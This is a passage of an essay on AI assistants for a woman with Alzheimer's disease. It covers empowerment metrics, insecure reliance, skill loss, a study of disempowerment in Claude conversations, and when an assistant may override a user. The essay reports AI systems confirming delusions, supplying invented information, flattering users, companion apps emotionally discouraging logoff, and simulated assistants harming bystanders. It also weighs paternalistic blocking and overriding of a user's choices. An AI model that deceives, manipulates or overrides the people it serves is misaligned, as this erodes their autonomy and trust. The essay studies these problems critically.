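Some assistants harmed the bystander by staying on the square she wanted to reach. Others left her trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. The goal-inferring assistant froze her whenever she moved near the user, probably because her movements interfered with the user's progress. The empowerment assistant did this less, and Yang and colleagues suggest this was because its training had already allowed for a bystander who moves at random. Empowerment therefore did better than inferring goals when the assistant was most capable, though it still harmed bystanders in more than a quarter of the layouts.

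Either Ruth or Anna could be the bystander. If the assistant works for Ruth, it might fill Anna's calendar so that Ruth can get a lift anywhere at any time, and Anna's own plans would make little difference to how she spends her evenings. If it works for Anna, it might give her a remote lock on her mother's stove. This is close to freezing the bystander, since Ruth could turn the knob but nothing would happen.

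One possible remedy is for the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this in 106 layouts where the ordinary empowerment assistant had harmed the bystander. The bystander's influence increased in 52% of the layouts and did not change significantly in the rest, but users achieved significantly fewer of their goals.

The sum also can't be used to decide who should control the stove, because it is 1 bit with or without the lock. Ruth has that bit when there is no lock, since she decides whether the stove goes on, and adding the lock transfers it to Anna.

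Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that favours those who have least:

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*)

Here the sum covers all the people affected, and a larger ξ gives more protection to the least powerful. Suppose ξ is 1 and, apart from the stove, Ruth has 2 bits and Anna has 4. Leaving the stove to Ruth gives them 3 and 4 bits and a *P* of 2.42. Giving it to Anna leaves them with 2 and 5 bits and a *P* of 1.83. *P* is higher when Ruth controls the stove, but only because she has less power elsewhere. If Anna had fewer options than her mother, *P* would be higher with Anna controlling the lock. A better reason to leave the stove to Ruth is that the kitchen is hers, which falls under Nussbaum's heading of control over one's environment.

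### Which repairs need to know what Ruth values

Modelling impaired choice requires no information about Ruth's values. In Heitzig and Potham's formula, impaired choice lowers her chance of achieving a goal when many options could confuse her. The table applies the formula to Saturday evening, with ζ set to 2 and β again representing how reliably she picks the option she wants.

| Ruth's options | Empowerment | Power if β = 2 | Power if β = 4 |
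|---|---|---|---|
| The original four | 2.00 bits | 1.02 bits | 1.85 bits |
| Five, including a dinner | 2.32 bits | 1.07 bits | 2.12 bits |
| Sixteen, including twelve more channels | 4.00 bits | 0.80 bits | 3.30 bits |

When Ruth is easily confused, the dinner now scores higher than the channels, but only because five options are easier to manage than sixteen. One extra channel would score exactly as well as the dinner, and when she is thinking more clearly, the sixteen options score higher again. The repair usefully stops an assistant from overwhelming her, but it doesn't make the assistant any better at telling which options matter.

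It also gives an assistant a reason to restrict people it judges to be confused. At a β of 2, the best number of options is about six, and at a β of 1, it is two. Offering Ruth two dishes instead of six may be the right help on a bad evening. But if the developer has underestimated her, she loses freedom even though the measure goes up.

Thresholds require a public judgment about which capabilities matter, but not Ruth's own values. A developer could require at least one bit under each of Nussbaum's ten headings and ignore gains beyond that minimum. The extra channels would then add nothing, because Ruth already has a choice under play. If she had no way to see her friends, being able to invite them would bring affiliation up to the minimum. Someone would have to classify each future under a heading, which requires the understanding of meaning that empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.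 Counting bits within a heading also sets a weak test, since a choice between two radio phone-ins might meet the minimum for affiliation.

Heitzig and Potham's ξ acts as a kind of threshold. If ξ is 2, no gain to three other people who each have 1 bit can make up for taking away one person's last bit. This resembles Nussbaum's refusal to let gains elsewhere compensate for a shortfall, but she protects particular capabilities, whereas the formula would protect Ruth's last remaining choice equally whether it was between two friends or two channels.

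Weighting the options is the most direct fix, but it again requires the assistant to know what Ruth values, though it may not need to know much. If hosting counts for *h* and each new channel for *w*, the dinner scores higher whenever *h* is greater than 12*w*, so the assistant only needs to know that one dinner is worth more to her than twelve channels. Heitzig and Potham suggest starting with general assumptions about people's goals and updating them as the assistant gets to know the person. The faster the assistant updates, the more this method resembles an assistance game.

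An assistant that learned the weights from Ruth's recent requests would run into the problem of adaptive preferences. After a few months without a working stove, she might stop asking about dinners, and the weight on hosting would fall towards zero when the assistant should be helping to make hosting possible again. The weights should therefore come from her considered values and fall slowly when she has lost the means to act on them. *Who's in Charge?* goes further and makes acting in line with one's own values central to its definition of empowerment. That is closer to what most people mean by the word, but nobody can calculate it from actions and their effects alone.

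Empowerment may be more useful as a limit on an assistant than as its aim. Heitzig and Potham mention an assistant that carries out a person's wishes as long as people's long-term power does not fall. Ruth's disease makes this limit impossible to meet. Yang and colleagues' comparison with a reference assistant suggests a more realistic limit, that Ruth should not lose more options under any of Nussbaum's headings than she would with an assistant that only carried out her requests. A developer could test this in simulation before release, but the result would depend on how well the simulation represented people with memory loss, and none of these experiments included such people.

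## Ability with help, and the loss of unaided ability

Suppose Ruth gives her dinner for friends on Saturday. The assistant orders the food, keeps track of the oven and reads out each step. On Monday the service goes down, and Ruth cannot get past chopping an onion. Her daughter Anna concludes that Ruth can no longer cook, but Ruth points out that she cooked for five on Saturday.

With the assistant's help, Ruth can host a dinner. Her *unaided ability*, what she can still do without the assistant, is now limited to making a sandwich. If what she can do with help counts as her own capability, the assistant has served her well. Otherwise, it may have hidden or even caused a loss of ability.

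Nussbaum's definitions favour counting ability with help as a capability, because her thresholds apply to combined capabilities, which include outside conditions such as an assistant. But this leaves open how dependable the help must be, and whether a person has to do some things for herself.

### Independence as control

Disabled people had an answer to this long before AI assistants existed. In *Independent Living, Politics and Policy in the United Kingdom*, the sociologist Colin Barnes traces the independent living movement partly to American universities, some of which helped students with severe impairments attend ordinary courses in the 1960s. Such help was rare off campus, so the students set up centres that disabled people ran themselves.

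Ratzka (2003) writes in *What is Independent Living* that people in the independent living movement want the choice and control over daily life that everyone else takes for granted, not to do everything by themselves. A United Nations committee likewise warned in 2017 against equating independence with carrying out daily activities alone. Its examples of what people should control include what they eat, when they go to bed and whether they have "a tablecloth and candles on the table". By this standard, Ruth was independent on Saturday if she chose the guests, the menu and the candles, even though she could not have timed the potatoes herself. A woman who cooks well but whose daughter decides when she eats is less independent than Ruth.

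In *Policy Without Paternalism*, Begon builds a similar idea into the capability approach. She defines capabilities as opportunities to exercise control in certain areas of life, whereas Nussbaum defines them as opportunities to perform valuable functionings. On Begon's definition, who controls Ruth's meals matters much more than who does the physical work.

Critics have objected that the movement's ideas suit young, intellectually able, middle-class white men. Colin Barnes calls this a misrepresentation. He says the idea covers people with cognitive conditions too, and that anyone can make choices and should get help making them. The principle is right, but control is harder to secure for Ruth than for a wheelchair user who employs a helper. The wheelchair user can see whether the helper followed her instructions, but Ruth may not remember what she asked for, so she needs a record she can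 read or a person she trusts to check.

Philosophers of *relational autonomy* give a more general argument for counting abilities that depend on help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes how feminists came to reject the ideal of the self-made man, who governs himself because he needs nobody. On the *causal* version of their view, people develop and keep their autonomy through relationships with parents, teachers and friends. On the *constitutive* version, autonomy consists partly of conditions outside the person. If relying on others disqualified an ability, hardly anyone would have the capability to feed themselves, since few people can produce all their own food.

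The constitutive version also gives a reason for caution. The philosopher Marina Oshana holds that autonomous people must have actual power over the choices that shape their lives. On this view, the provider's power to change Ruth's assistant at will, which republicans would call domination, also limits her autonomy, no matter how clearly she thinks.

### Secure functionings

Wolff (2004), in *Disability Among Equals*, argues that a good society offers people "genuine opportunities for secure functionings". An opportunity is genuine only if others can reasonably expect the person to take the steps it requires, given the burden those steps would place on her and the burden her inaction would place on everyone else. A single mother could take a menial full-time job, but Wolff thinks many people would find it reasonable for her to refuse so that she can see her children to school. An assistant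 that works only when Ruth remembers this month's password gives her an opportunity in form only.

Wolff defines security as the absence of exceptional risk. He takes an example from Sen, the honey gatherers of the Sundarbans forest in India and Bangladesh, where tigers kill fifty or more of them every year. The survivors are also disadvantaged, because they live in fear, find it hard to plan and must spend effort on precautions. Wolff thinks that even a gatherer who never heard about the tigers and died of old age would be disadvantaged, though he admits that this is hard to argue either way. Wolff and de-Shalit later made risk central to their book *Disadvantage* (2007), from which Nussbaum took the idea of capability security.

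People can lose help without anyone intending harm. When Microsoft replaced DOS with Windows, many visually impaired people whose screen readers had worked with DOS could not do their jobs until compatible readers appeared. Wolff observes that they had already been vulnerable, perhaps without noticing. One failure can also cause several losses. If Ruth's assistant misses the electricity bill, she may lose the use of her fridge, heating and telephone. People also often protect one functioning by endangering another, as the honey gatherers do to get food. Ruth might make sure her bills are paid by giving the assistant access to her bank account, but this would expose her to fraud.

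This concern is broader than the republican worry about domination. A storm that brings down the telephone line doesn't dominate anyone, but it still makes Ruth's dinner insecure. A notice period, or a duty to keep the service running, would protect her from the company's decisions but not from the storm.

Ruth may still be safer relying on the assistant than on her own skills, because Alzheimer's disease puts every one of them at exceptional risk. A comparison should include everything she could fall back on. Suppose the assistant works on 98 Saturdays in 100. If Ruth could manage alone on three in ten of the remaining Saturdays, dinner would fail on 1.4% of all Saturdays. If she could not cook at all but a neighbour could step in half the time, it would fail on 1%, so the neighbour is a better safeguard than the skill, at least for getting dinner made.

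### Three kinds of reliance

*Harmless reliance* is reliance on help that a person controls and could replace or do without at no exceptional risk. *Insecure reliance* is reliance on help that could fail, change or disappear and leave the person vulnerable. *Autonomy erosion* is a gradual loss of the ability or the occasion to form one's own beliefs, judgments and plans. Reliance on an assistant can be both insecure and erosive of autonomy.

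Reliance on a wheelchair is usually harmless. The user decides where to go, and the chair doesn't affect where she wants to be. Wolff says something similar about glasses, which leave the impairment in place but can stop it from being a disability. But much depends on the arrangements for repairing or replacing the device. The reliance is harmless if a local shop can lend a replacement the same afternoon, but insecure if only one distant company can repair a powered chair and takes six weeks to do it.

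A speech device, which voices what a person types or selects, carries a greater risk because its failure also removes her means of asking for help. A printed letter board and a few people who can read her gestures would make her ability to communicate much more secure. AI that suggests whole sentences adds a different problem. Choosing "I'm fine, thank you" may take a second, while spelling out what she meant takes a minute. An occasional shortcut does no harm, but if she begins to plan her remarks around the suggestions, she loses chances to express her own judgment, even though the device works perfectly.

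Ruth's reliance on an agent to pay her bills is clearly insecure, since she cannot check its work, but it need not erode her autonomy. *Who's in Charge?* argues that losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needs that skill to see the world accurately, to judge by her own values or to act on them. In the paper's example, someone who has satellite navigation is not disempowered by losing the ability to navigate by the stars. Paying the gas bill seems to be similar, but deciding whether to lend money to a nephew does not, so the agent could pay the fixed bills and leave loans and gifts to Ruth.

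The last case is an assistant that forms its user's opinions. Suppose Ruth asks it every evening what to think about the council's plan to close the day centre, about a friend's remark, and about Anna. A person can take advice and change her mind because of it while remaining autonomous. But because Ruth defers willingly, it is hard to say when she defers too much.

Feminist philosophers have debated this using Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife. She wears what her husband likes, invites the guests he wants, and rarely forms values of her own. In Harry Frankfurt's theory, a preference is autonomous if the person identifies with it wholeheartedly, as she seems to. But someone might also identify wholeheartedly with preferences that a hypnotist had implanted. John Christman therefore asks whether she would reject the preference, or feel repelled by it, if she reflected on how she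 had acquired it. Paul Benson objects that people can absorb a norm so deeply that they would see nothing wrong with how they acquired it.

Andrea Westlund's proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, is easier to apply to an assistant. She requires people to be answerable to others for their commitments. When a friend at dinner says that the day centre should stay open, Ruth should be able to defend her view by appealing to something she cares about. If she can say only that the assistant thinks so, that is a warning sign but not proof, because a person with Alzheimer's disease can forget the reason for an opinion and still hold it. It would help to see whether she can better defend opinions she formed without the assistant.

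Insecure reliance and autonomy erosion need different remedies. Spare equipment, backups and a reliable provider can make insecure reliance harmless, but they don't stop erosion. An assistant that is always available may even make erosion worse, because Ruth never has an evening when she must work something out for herself.

### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* is the first large study of whether assistants affect people's beliefs, values and actions in this way. Its researchers, two of them at Anthropic, which makes Claude, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model filtered out barely relevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. In a validation test, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's,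 which is a fairly lenient standard on a four-level scale.

The researchers could not see what happened in people's lives, so they mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, the presence of conditions in which harm could occur. They distinguished three forms of it, and Anthropic's summary of the study gives the rates of severe cases.

| Form | What a severe case looks like | Rate |
|---|---|---|
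| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically hands moral judgments to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each form. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one form, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

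The study also looked for four *amplifying factors*, which may make disempowerment more likely but are not disempowering in themselves. Signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe attachment to the AI appeared in 1 in 1,200, severe reliance in 1 in 2,500, and extreme deference to its authority in 1 in 3,900. Disempowerment potential generally became more common as each factor became more severe. These shares of conversations can't be converted into shares of users, because someone who relies heavily on Claude may have many conversations with it.

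Some conversations contained signs that harm had followed. About 1 in 2,100 contained evidence that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and about 1 in 5,600 that a user had taken an action at odds with their own values. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since many people who regret a message never return to the chat to say so.

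The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three forms, users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted a judgment that was not their own, but stayed above average when they had come to believe something false. Suppose Ruth mislays her purse, suspects Anna of taking it, and the assistant agrees with her. She might well give the conversation a thumbs up, and would have no reason to change her mind later.

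The researchers also tested a *preference model*, a type of reward model that developers use in training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated up to 32 answers to each, and had the preference model choose the best. Its choices were about as disempowering as answers picked at random. Training on ordinary preferences therefore seems unlikely to remove the problem, even if it does not make it much worse.

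Anthropic stresses that most of these users were not manipulated against their will. They asked Claude what to do or say, and it told them. The Deferential Wife shows why they may still not have been acting autonomously, although Anthropic also notes that deference is often fine, as when patients defer to doctors.

For a user like Ruth, the study's main limitation is that it examined conversations one at a time. A person's autonomy erodes over months, and a single conversation can only show an opportunity for that to happen. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether this reflected a change in Claude, in its users or in the kinds of conversation people chose to rate. They also did not report results for older people or people with dementia.

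### Relying on an assistant for company

Ruth also talks to the assistant because she is lonely. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School examined this use in "AI Companions for Dementia", a 2025 comment in *Nature Mental Health*. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Navigating the Promise and Peril of AI Companions for Older Adults* reports that he sees benefits. Roughly a third of older people say they feel isolated, and an AI companion can respond patiently however often they repeat a story. Short daily exchanges with a chatbot have eased loneliness within a week, especially for people who were loneliest at the start.

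A week is long enough to show that a conversation is comforting, but too short to show whether someone has stopped phoning her friends. De Freitas worries that AI companions could displace human contact, which is known to help delay the onset and progression of dementia. Older people might also come to feel that they are a burden and do not deserve human company. He warns that language models' tendency to agree with users could reinforce the delusions and hallucinations of some people with dementia. His research found that companion apps sometimes use emotional messages to keep people from logging off.

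If Ruth chats with the assistant on evenings when nobody is free, and sees her friends as often as before, the reliance is probably harmless. The reliance is insecure, though, if she has grown attached to a voice and manner that the provider may retire in the next update. Someone with memory loss might not understand why her companion had changed. If the assistant replaces her friends, she loses affiliation, one of Nussbaum's central capabilities. She also loses the people most likely to tell her that Anna did not take her purse. On the causal version of relational autonomy, losing friends can therefore erode her judgment even if the assistant never tries to influence it.

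De Freitas wrote that researchers still had to establish whether the benefits of humanlike AI outweigh its risks for older adults. He said they should ask the people who use it, not just others with opinions about them. He wants regulators to require trials of the products that companies sell. The most useful trial for Ruth would last at least several months and record how often participants see other people as well as how lonely they feel.

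### Experiments on skill loss

Whether an assistant weakens the abilities it replaces is a separate question, and it calls for a careful comparison. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines the effect on a decision-maker's skill, λ, as

λ = (unaided performance after repeated help) − (unaided performance at the same time if there had been no help)

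If λ is negative, the help has caused deskilling. Suppose Ruth could plan eight dinners in ten by herself in January but only four by December. Without the assistant, the disease would have reduced her to five. Her ability has fallen by four, but λ is −1, because the disease accounts for the other three. If practising with the assistant had kept her at six, λ would be +1 even though her ability had still declined.

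Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. Some participants worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, which would give answers on request, while the others worked without AI. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

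| Task | People analysed | Correct after losing the AI | Correct with no AI throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, with a better design | 585 | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% |

In the first experiment, the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems. Someone who was bad at fractions could pass this check by copying the AI's answers, so the AI group probably kept more weak participants. When the researchers tested everyone's ability beforehand instead, the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. People who had lost access to the AI also skipped more problems in all three experiments, but in the second experiment the difference could have been due to chance.

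How people used the AI may matter more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, people who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles and a simulated assistant, has the same limitation. People asked for help more often when asking cost less, and those who asked did worse after the help ended.

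Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after 10 to 15 minutes with the AI. That is too short a time to forget how to subtract fractions. A likelier explanation is that the other group had spent the time practising, and that some AI users had lost patience with working things out. The experiments cannot show whether the effect lasts until the next day or grows over months of use.

Longer experiments have mostly studied people learning something new. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes one by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics. Students with unrestricted AI did better than students without it during practice, but worse once the AI was taken away. A version designed to tutor students largely prevented this harm. According to *The enrichment paradox* (2026), the students with unrestricted access scored 17% lower on exams after four 90-minute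 sessions.

*Brainrot* (2026) describes a trial in which almost 1,000 management consultants took on data science tasks. Those with generative AI did the tasks better, but they were worse at answering technical questions about the skills involved. They were also worse at recognising the AI's limitations and more confident in what it could do. That combination would be dangerous for Ruth, who already has trouble checking the assistant's work.

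*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also cites Karny and colleagues (2024), who found an immediate benefit from assistance and detected no later decline in skill. The paper concludes that the experiments on students, online participants and programmers do not establish a lasting loss of skill.

Ruth has known how to cook for decades, so research on experienced professionals is closer to her case. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). They looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without the tool, comparing those from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4%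 to 22.4%.

This study was not a randomised experiment. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that it included only 19 doctors, and that the before and after groups of patients differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. If the doctors had lost skill, one would expect the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths to fall, but neither fell significantly. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautions against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

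Older research on pilots gives a better hint of what might happen in cooking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that Casner and colleagues (2014) found automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. If cooking is similar, Ruth will still chop onions well, but an assistant that announces every step may weaken her sense of where she is in the recipe, an ability her disease is already damaging.

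All this research concerns students, professionals and online volunteers, not people who depend on an assistant. Any effect could be larger in Ruth, because she may find it harder to relearn what she has stopped practising, or smaller, because she learned her recipes so long ago. Researchers would need to study people like her to find out.

### Keeping a skill that will go anyway

Even if help speeds up the loss of a skill, preventing that may not be worth the effort. Suppose that regular practice would let Ruth plan a dinner alone for ten more months instead of six. If each month with the skill is worth *v* to her, and the effort and frustration of each month of practice are a burden of *c*, practice is worthwhile when 4*v* is greater than 10*c*. A child who learns fractions may use them for sixty years, so almost any reasonable amount of practice is worthwhile, but Ruth gains only four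 months. Advice that suits schools, such as making the AI withhold answers, could burden her more than it helps.

A skill can be worth having as a safeguard, as a way to check the assistant, or because the person values doing the thing herself. Ruth has little reason of any of these kinds to keep paying her own bills. Direct debits are a better safeguard than her arithmetic, Anna or the bank can watch for strange payments, and Ruth has never enjoyed paperwork. If an afternoon with the bills leaves her in tears, the assistant should take them over.

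Cooking is different because Ruth values doing it as well as having the meal. If a neighbour brings a casserole, she has dinner but misses the evening of cooking she wanted. While she still enjoys the practice, *c* is zero or less, and even a short extension is worth having. An assistant could then wait a little before each prompt, or use one of the designs that leave part of the task to the user. This stops being kind when the pauses mainly remind her of what she has lost. Ruth should have the main say in when that happens, and it would help to ask her now which skills she most wants to keep.

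Another problem with the argument that decline will take a skill anyway is that it would justify handing every task to the assistant on the day of the diagnosis. In Meng and colleagues' study, such early protection restricted people with mild impairment. It may also be hard to undo, since a person with Alzheimer's disease may never recover a skill she has stopped using. If the assistant instead leaves her too much to do, it can usually correct that the following week. When it is unclear whether the assistant is helping too much or too little, this difference is a reason to leave Ruth the tasks she cares about, provided that failure would not be dangerous, as it could be if she managed her tablets unaided.

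Ruth's ability to form and act on her own judgments deserves the longest protection. The philosopher Diana Meyers treats autonomy as a set of skills for discovering what one cares about, defining oneself and directing one's life (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If she is right, these skills could also weaken without use, and a neighbour or a direct debit cannot replace them. Meyers also separates deciding in particular situations from deciding the course of one's life, and a person can keep the first ability after losing the second. Ruth may one day be unable to weigh up a move to a care home but still know whom she wants to invite for a meal. An assistant should still ask her about this, even after it has taken over the shopping, the timer and the oven.

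## When an assistant may override a user

Suppose Ruth takes a tablet every evening for her blood pressure. One night she tells the assistant that she is sick of tablets and will not take it. The assistant could accept her answer, ask why, repeat the reminder every ten minutes or tell Anna. *Paternalism* means interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. An assistant can do this by refusing a request, blocking a payment, locking a door, withholding information or reporting the person to someone else.

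Critics think the capability approach is paternalist even before an assistant does any of these things. A list of central capabilities includes things that are considered good for people whether or not they want them, so a developer who builds an assistant around the list has formed a view about what is good for Ruth without meeting her. The usual reply is that the list protects opportunities and leaves their use to the person, so Ruth must be able to eat well but may choose to eat only toast.

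Course notes from Pomona College point out a drawback of this reply. Someone with adaptive preferences who is free to choose will choose by those preferences, so the approach does not solve the problem it identified. Capability theorists can accept this in most cases, because they object more to the missing opportunity than to the choice, but the case of tablets is harder for them.

### Opportunities that people must use to keep

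Ruth can skip lunch today and still eat tomorrow, but if she stops taking her tablets for a year, a stroke could leave her unable to cook, walk or hold a conversation. An assistant that aims to preserve her capabilities therefore has a reason to get her to take the tablets, which means promoting a functioning.

Claassen (2014) argues in *Capability Paternalism* that a capability theory is paternalist to the extent that it promotes functionings instead of the corresponding capabilities. Defenders of capability theories say they will do this only in exceptional cases. Claassen derives five categories of exception from Nussbaum's own statements and argues that some of them tend to expand until they are no longer exceptional. This could easily happen with an assistant. Ruth needs food and medicine to stay able to do other things, but she also needs sleep, exercise and visits to the dentist. She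 has to see her friends to keep those friendships, and to practice cooking to stay good at it. An assistant that enforced everything her later capabilities depend on would control her whole day.

Claassen identifies three issues that decide how far this goes: how high the thresholds are, how many capabilities are on the list, and how the theory treats people who lose a capability through their own choices. If the threshold for health is being well enough to live at home, Ruth may need her tablets. If it is the best health she could achieve, she may also have to give up butter. The third issue is the hardest. If Ruth understands that stopping the tablets could cause a stroke and stops anyway, someone has to decide whether she was entitled to take that risk or whether others should have prevented the stroke.

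It also matters whether the assistant considers one evening or the whole year. Suppose that missing every tablet for a year would raise her risk of a stroke by two percentage points. Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 18,000 for each missed tablet. The danger on any single evening is too small to justify overriding her, but repeated misses call for a response. The assistant could ask her on a calm morning whether she wants to stop. If the tablets make her dizzy, it could help her ring the doctor. She might then go back to taking a tablet every evening without being forced to.

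### Four criteria for justified paternalism

London and Heidari set out in *Beneficent Intelligence* when interfering with a competent adult is justified. They adapt an example from a 1980 paper by Goldman. Two friends are talking on a subway platform, and one of them, who wants to go uptown, absent-mindedly boards the downtown train. The other has no time to explain and drags him off. This is justified because four conditions hold:

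- The friend knows what he would choose if he were informed and thinking carefully, given his considered values.
- He is unaware of a fact that would change his choice.
- There is no way, in the circumstances, to tell him so that he can choose for himself.
- The burden of the interference does not outweigh the risk of leaving him alone.

London and Heidari added the test of proportion to Goldman's three conditions. The friend would fail this test by injuring him or by stopping the whole train. London and Heidari expect justified cases to be rare, and they warn developers not to treat the criteria as a reason to build paternalistic systems. People are often wrong about what someone else values, and acting on that mistake restricts the person without any benefit.

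Suppose Ruth reads about callers who pretend to be a relative in trouble. She asks the assistant to hold any purchase of gift cards for 24 hours if an unknown number has rung her that day. London and Heidari approve of such a block when the person sets it up herself against something specific she can foresee, and it is limited in duration and extent. They compare it to software that people install before a night of drinking to stop themselves sending messages they would regret.

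Three weeks later, a man tells Ruth that he is her nephew, is in jail and needs £400. She doesn't know that he is an impostor, but she has already told the assistant what she would choose when calm. The assistant should tell her about the impostor, but this may not work because she is frightened and he has warned her to trust nobody. Delaying the purchase by a day is a small burden, even if it turns out to be a birthday present.

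Ruth now orders the assistant to lift the block. If it obeys, the block fails on the one occasion she wanted it for. *Psychiatric Advance Directives* (2019) argues that in mental health care, people's advance instructions should be able to override their current preferences. The argument is at least as strong for a short delay that Ruth chose recently and can cancel permanently the next morning. It would be much weaker for a block she could never remove.

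Suppose instead that Anna installs the same block while Ruth is out. This block fails the condition that there was no way to inform Ruth, because Anna could easily have explained it and asked her first. An auditor who looked only at the moment of the call would miss this and rate the block as highly as Ruth's, so the auditor would need to know who chose the rule and when, as well as what happened when it took effect. If Anna explains the block and Ruth agrees to it, it becomes Ruth's own. If Ruth understands the danger and says she would rather lose £400 than ask permission to buy a present, the block overrides her considered values.

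Hidden monitoring is the clearest failure. Suppose Anna has the assistant send her a daily record of her mother Ruth's calls, meals and use of the stove, and tells it not to mention this to Ruth. Anna knows that Ruth dislikes being watched, so she cannot claim to be doing what Ruth would choose. Anna could tell Ruth at any time but doesn't, because Ruth would object. The monitoring also burdens Ruth continuously, while emergencies are rare. London and Heidari use a relative's monitoring system as an example of unjustified paternalism, and add that hiding what it records is deception.

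Reporting without asking is sometimes acceptable. If the smoke alarm sounds and Ruth doesn't answer, the assistant can call the fire service and meet all four conditions.

Memory loss complicates the condition about informing. Ruth may understand a warning and forget it ten minutes later. But if she can hold the facts in mind for long enough to choose, she has still had the chance to decide for herself. The law in England and Wales takes the same approach.

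### Capacity for a particular decision

Under the UK Parliament's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person lacks capacity only "in relation to a matter" and at a particular time. She must be unable to make the decision because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. To count as able, she must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate her decision by some means. Retaining the information for a short period can be enough.

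Ruth might therefore have capacity to choose Saturday's menu but not to remortgage her home. She might be able to decide about a loan to her nephew at 10 a.m. but not at 9 p.m. A single account setting for whether she is impaired would be wrong about many of her decisions, whether it was on or off.

The Act starts from a presumption that people have capacity. Nobody may treat Ruth as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help her have failed, or merely because she makes "an unwise decision". Nor can anyone establish that she lacks capacity merely from her age, her appearance, or a condition or behaviour that invites unjustified assumptions. An assistant can take many of the practicable steps, such as explaining a letter from the bank in plain words, showing the choices as pictures, and bringing up the loan in the morning.

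If Ruth lacks capacity to make a decision, whoever makes it for her must act in her best interests and first consider whether something less restrictive would work equally well. They must encourage her to take part and consider her past and present wishes, her beliefs and her values. They must also consider whether and when she is likely to regain capacity. If she is confused only because of an infection, the loan can probably wait until she recovers.

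Restraint has stricter conditions. A carer must reasonably believe that it is necessary to prevent harm, and it must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. Restraint includes restricting a person's movement "whether or not P [the person] resists", so a smart lock that keeps Ruth indoors at night would probably count even if she never tried the door.

Ruth can give Anna authority to make decisions for her through a *lasting power of attorney*, a registered document that Ruth must sign while she still has capacity. Being Ruth's daughter or holding the administrator's password does not by itself give Anna that authority. A power over personal welfare lets Anna decide only matters for which Ruth lacks capacity, or for which Anna reasonably believes she does, and Anna must still follow the Act's principles. An assistant that follows whoever controls the account could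 easily give Anna more power than the law does.

Both the Act and London and Heidari's criteria call for respecting considered choices, trying to inform the person, and keeping any intervention proportionate. They differ over brief mistakes by people with full capacity. London and Heidari's criteria justify dragging the man off the wrong train, but the Act's rules on care would not, because he does not lack capacity in the ordinary sense.

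### Supported decision-making and Article 12

*Supported decision-making* means helping a person make and express her own decision instead of deciding for her. It is the core of Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others. *Legal capacity* is the standing to hold rights and act on them, for example by signing a contract. *Mental capacity* is a person's skill at making decisions. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the treaty, concludes in *General comment No. 1 (2014)* that limited mental capacity never justifies taking away legal capacity.

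The Committee rejects tests like the one in the Mental Capacity Act for two reasons. Officials apply them to disabled people in a discriminatory way, and the tests work only if an assessor can accurately judge what goes on in someone else's mind. People without a diagnosis also make unwise loans to their nephews, but nobody checks whether they weighed the information.

A person might get support by choosing someone she trusts to help with certain decisions, using a communication aid, or asking her bank to explain its terms in a format she understands. She can also leave instructions in advance. The Committee adds that she should decide when an advance instruction takes effect, and that this should not depend on a finding that she lacks mental capacity. Ruth's scam block meets this standard because an unknown caller triggers it, but it would not if it came on whenever the assistant judged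 her to be confused.

One aim of support is to build a person's confidence and skill so that she can manage with less support later, if she wishes. This aim suits someone with an intellectual disability who is learning to handle money, but someone with a progressive disease such as Ruth's will usually need more support over time.

Lawyers and UN bodies disagree about whether Article 12 of the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities ever permits deciding for someone. The Convention's Committee holds that support must never amount to substitute decision-making. It also holds that states must abolish systems that allow substitute decision-making, and that adding supported decision-making alongside them is not enough. If nobody can work out what a person wants after significant efforts, the Committee says others should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather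 than on her best interests.

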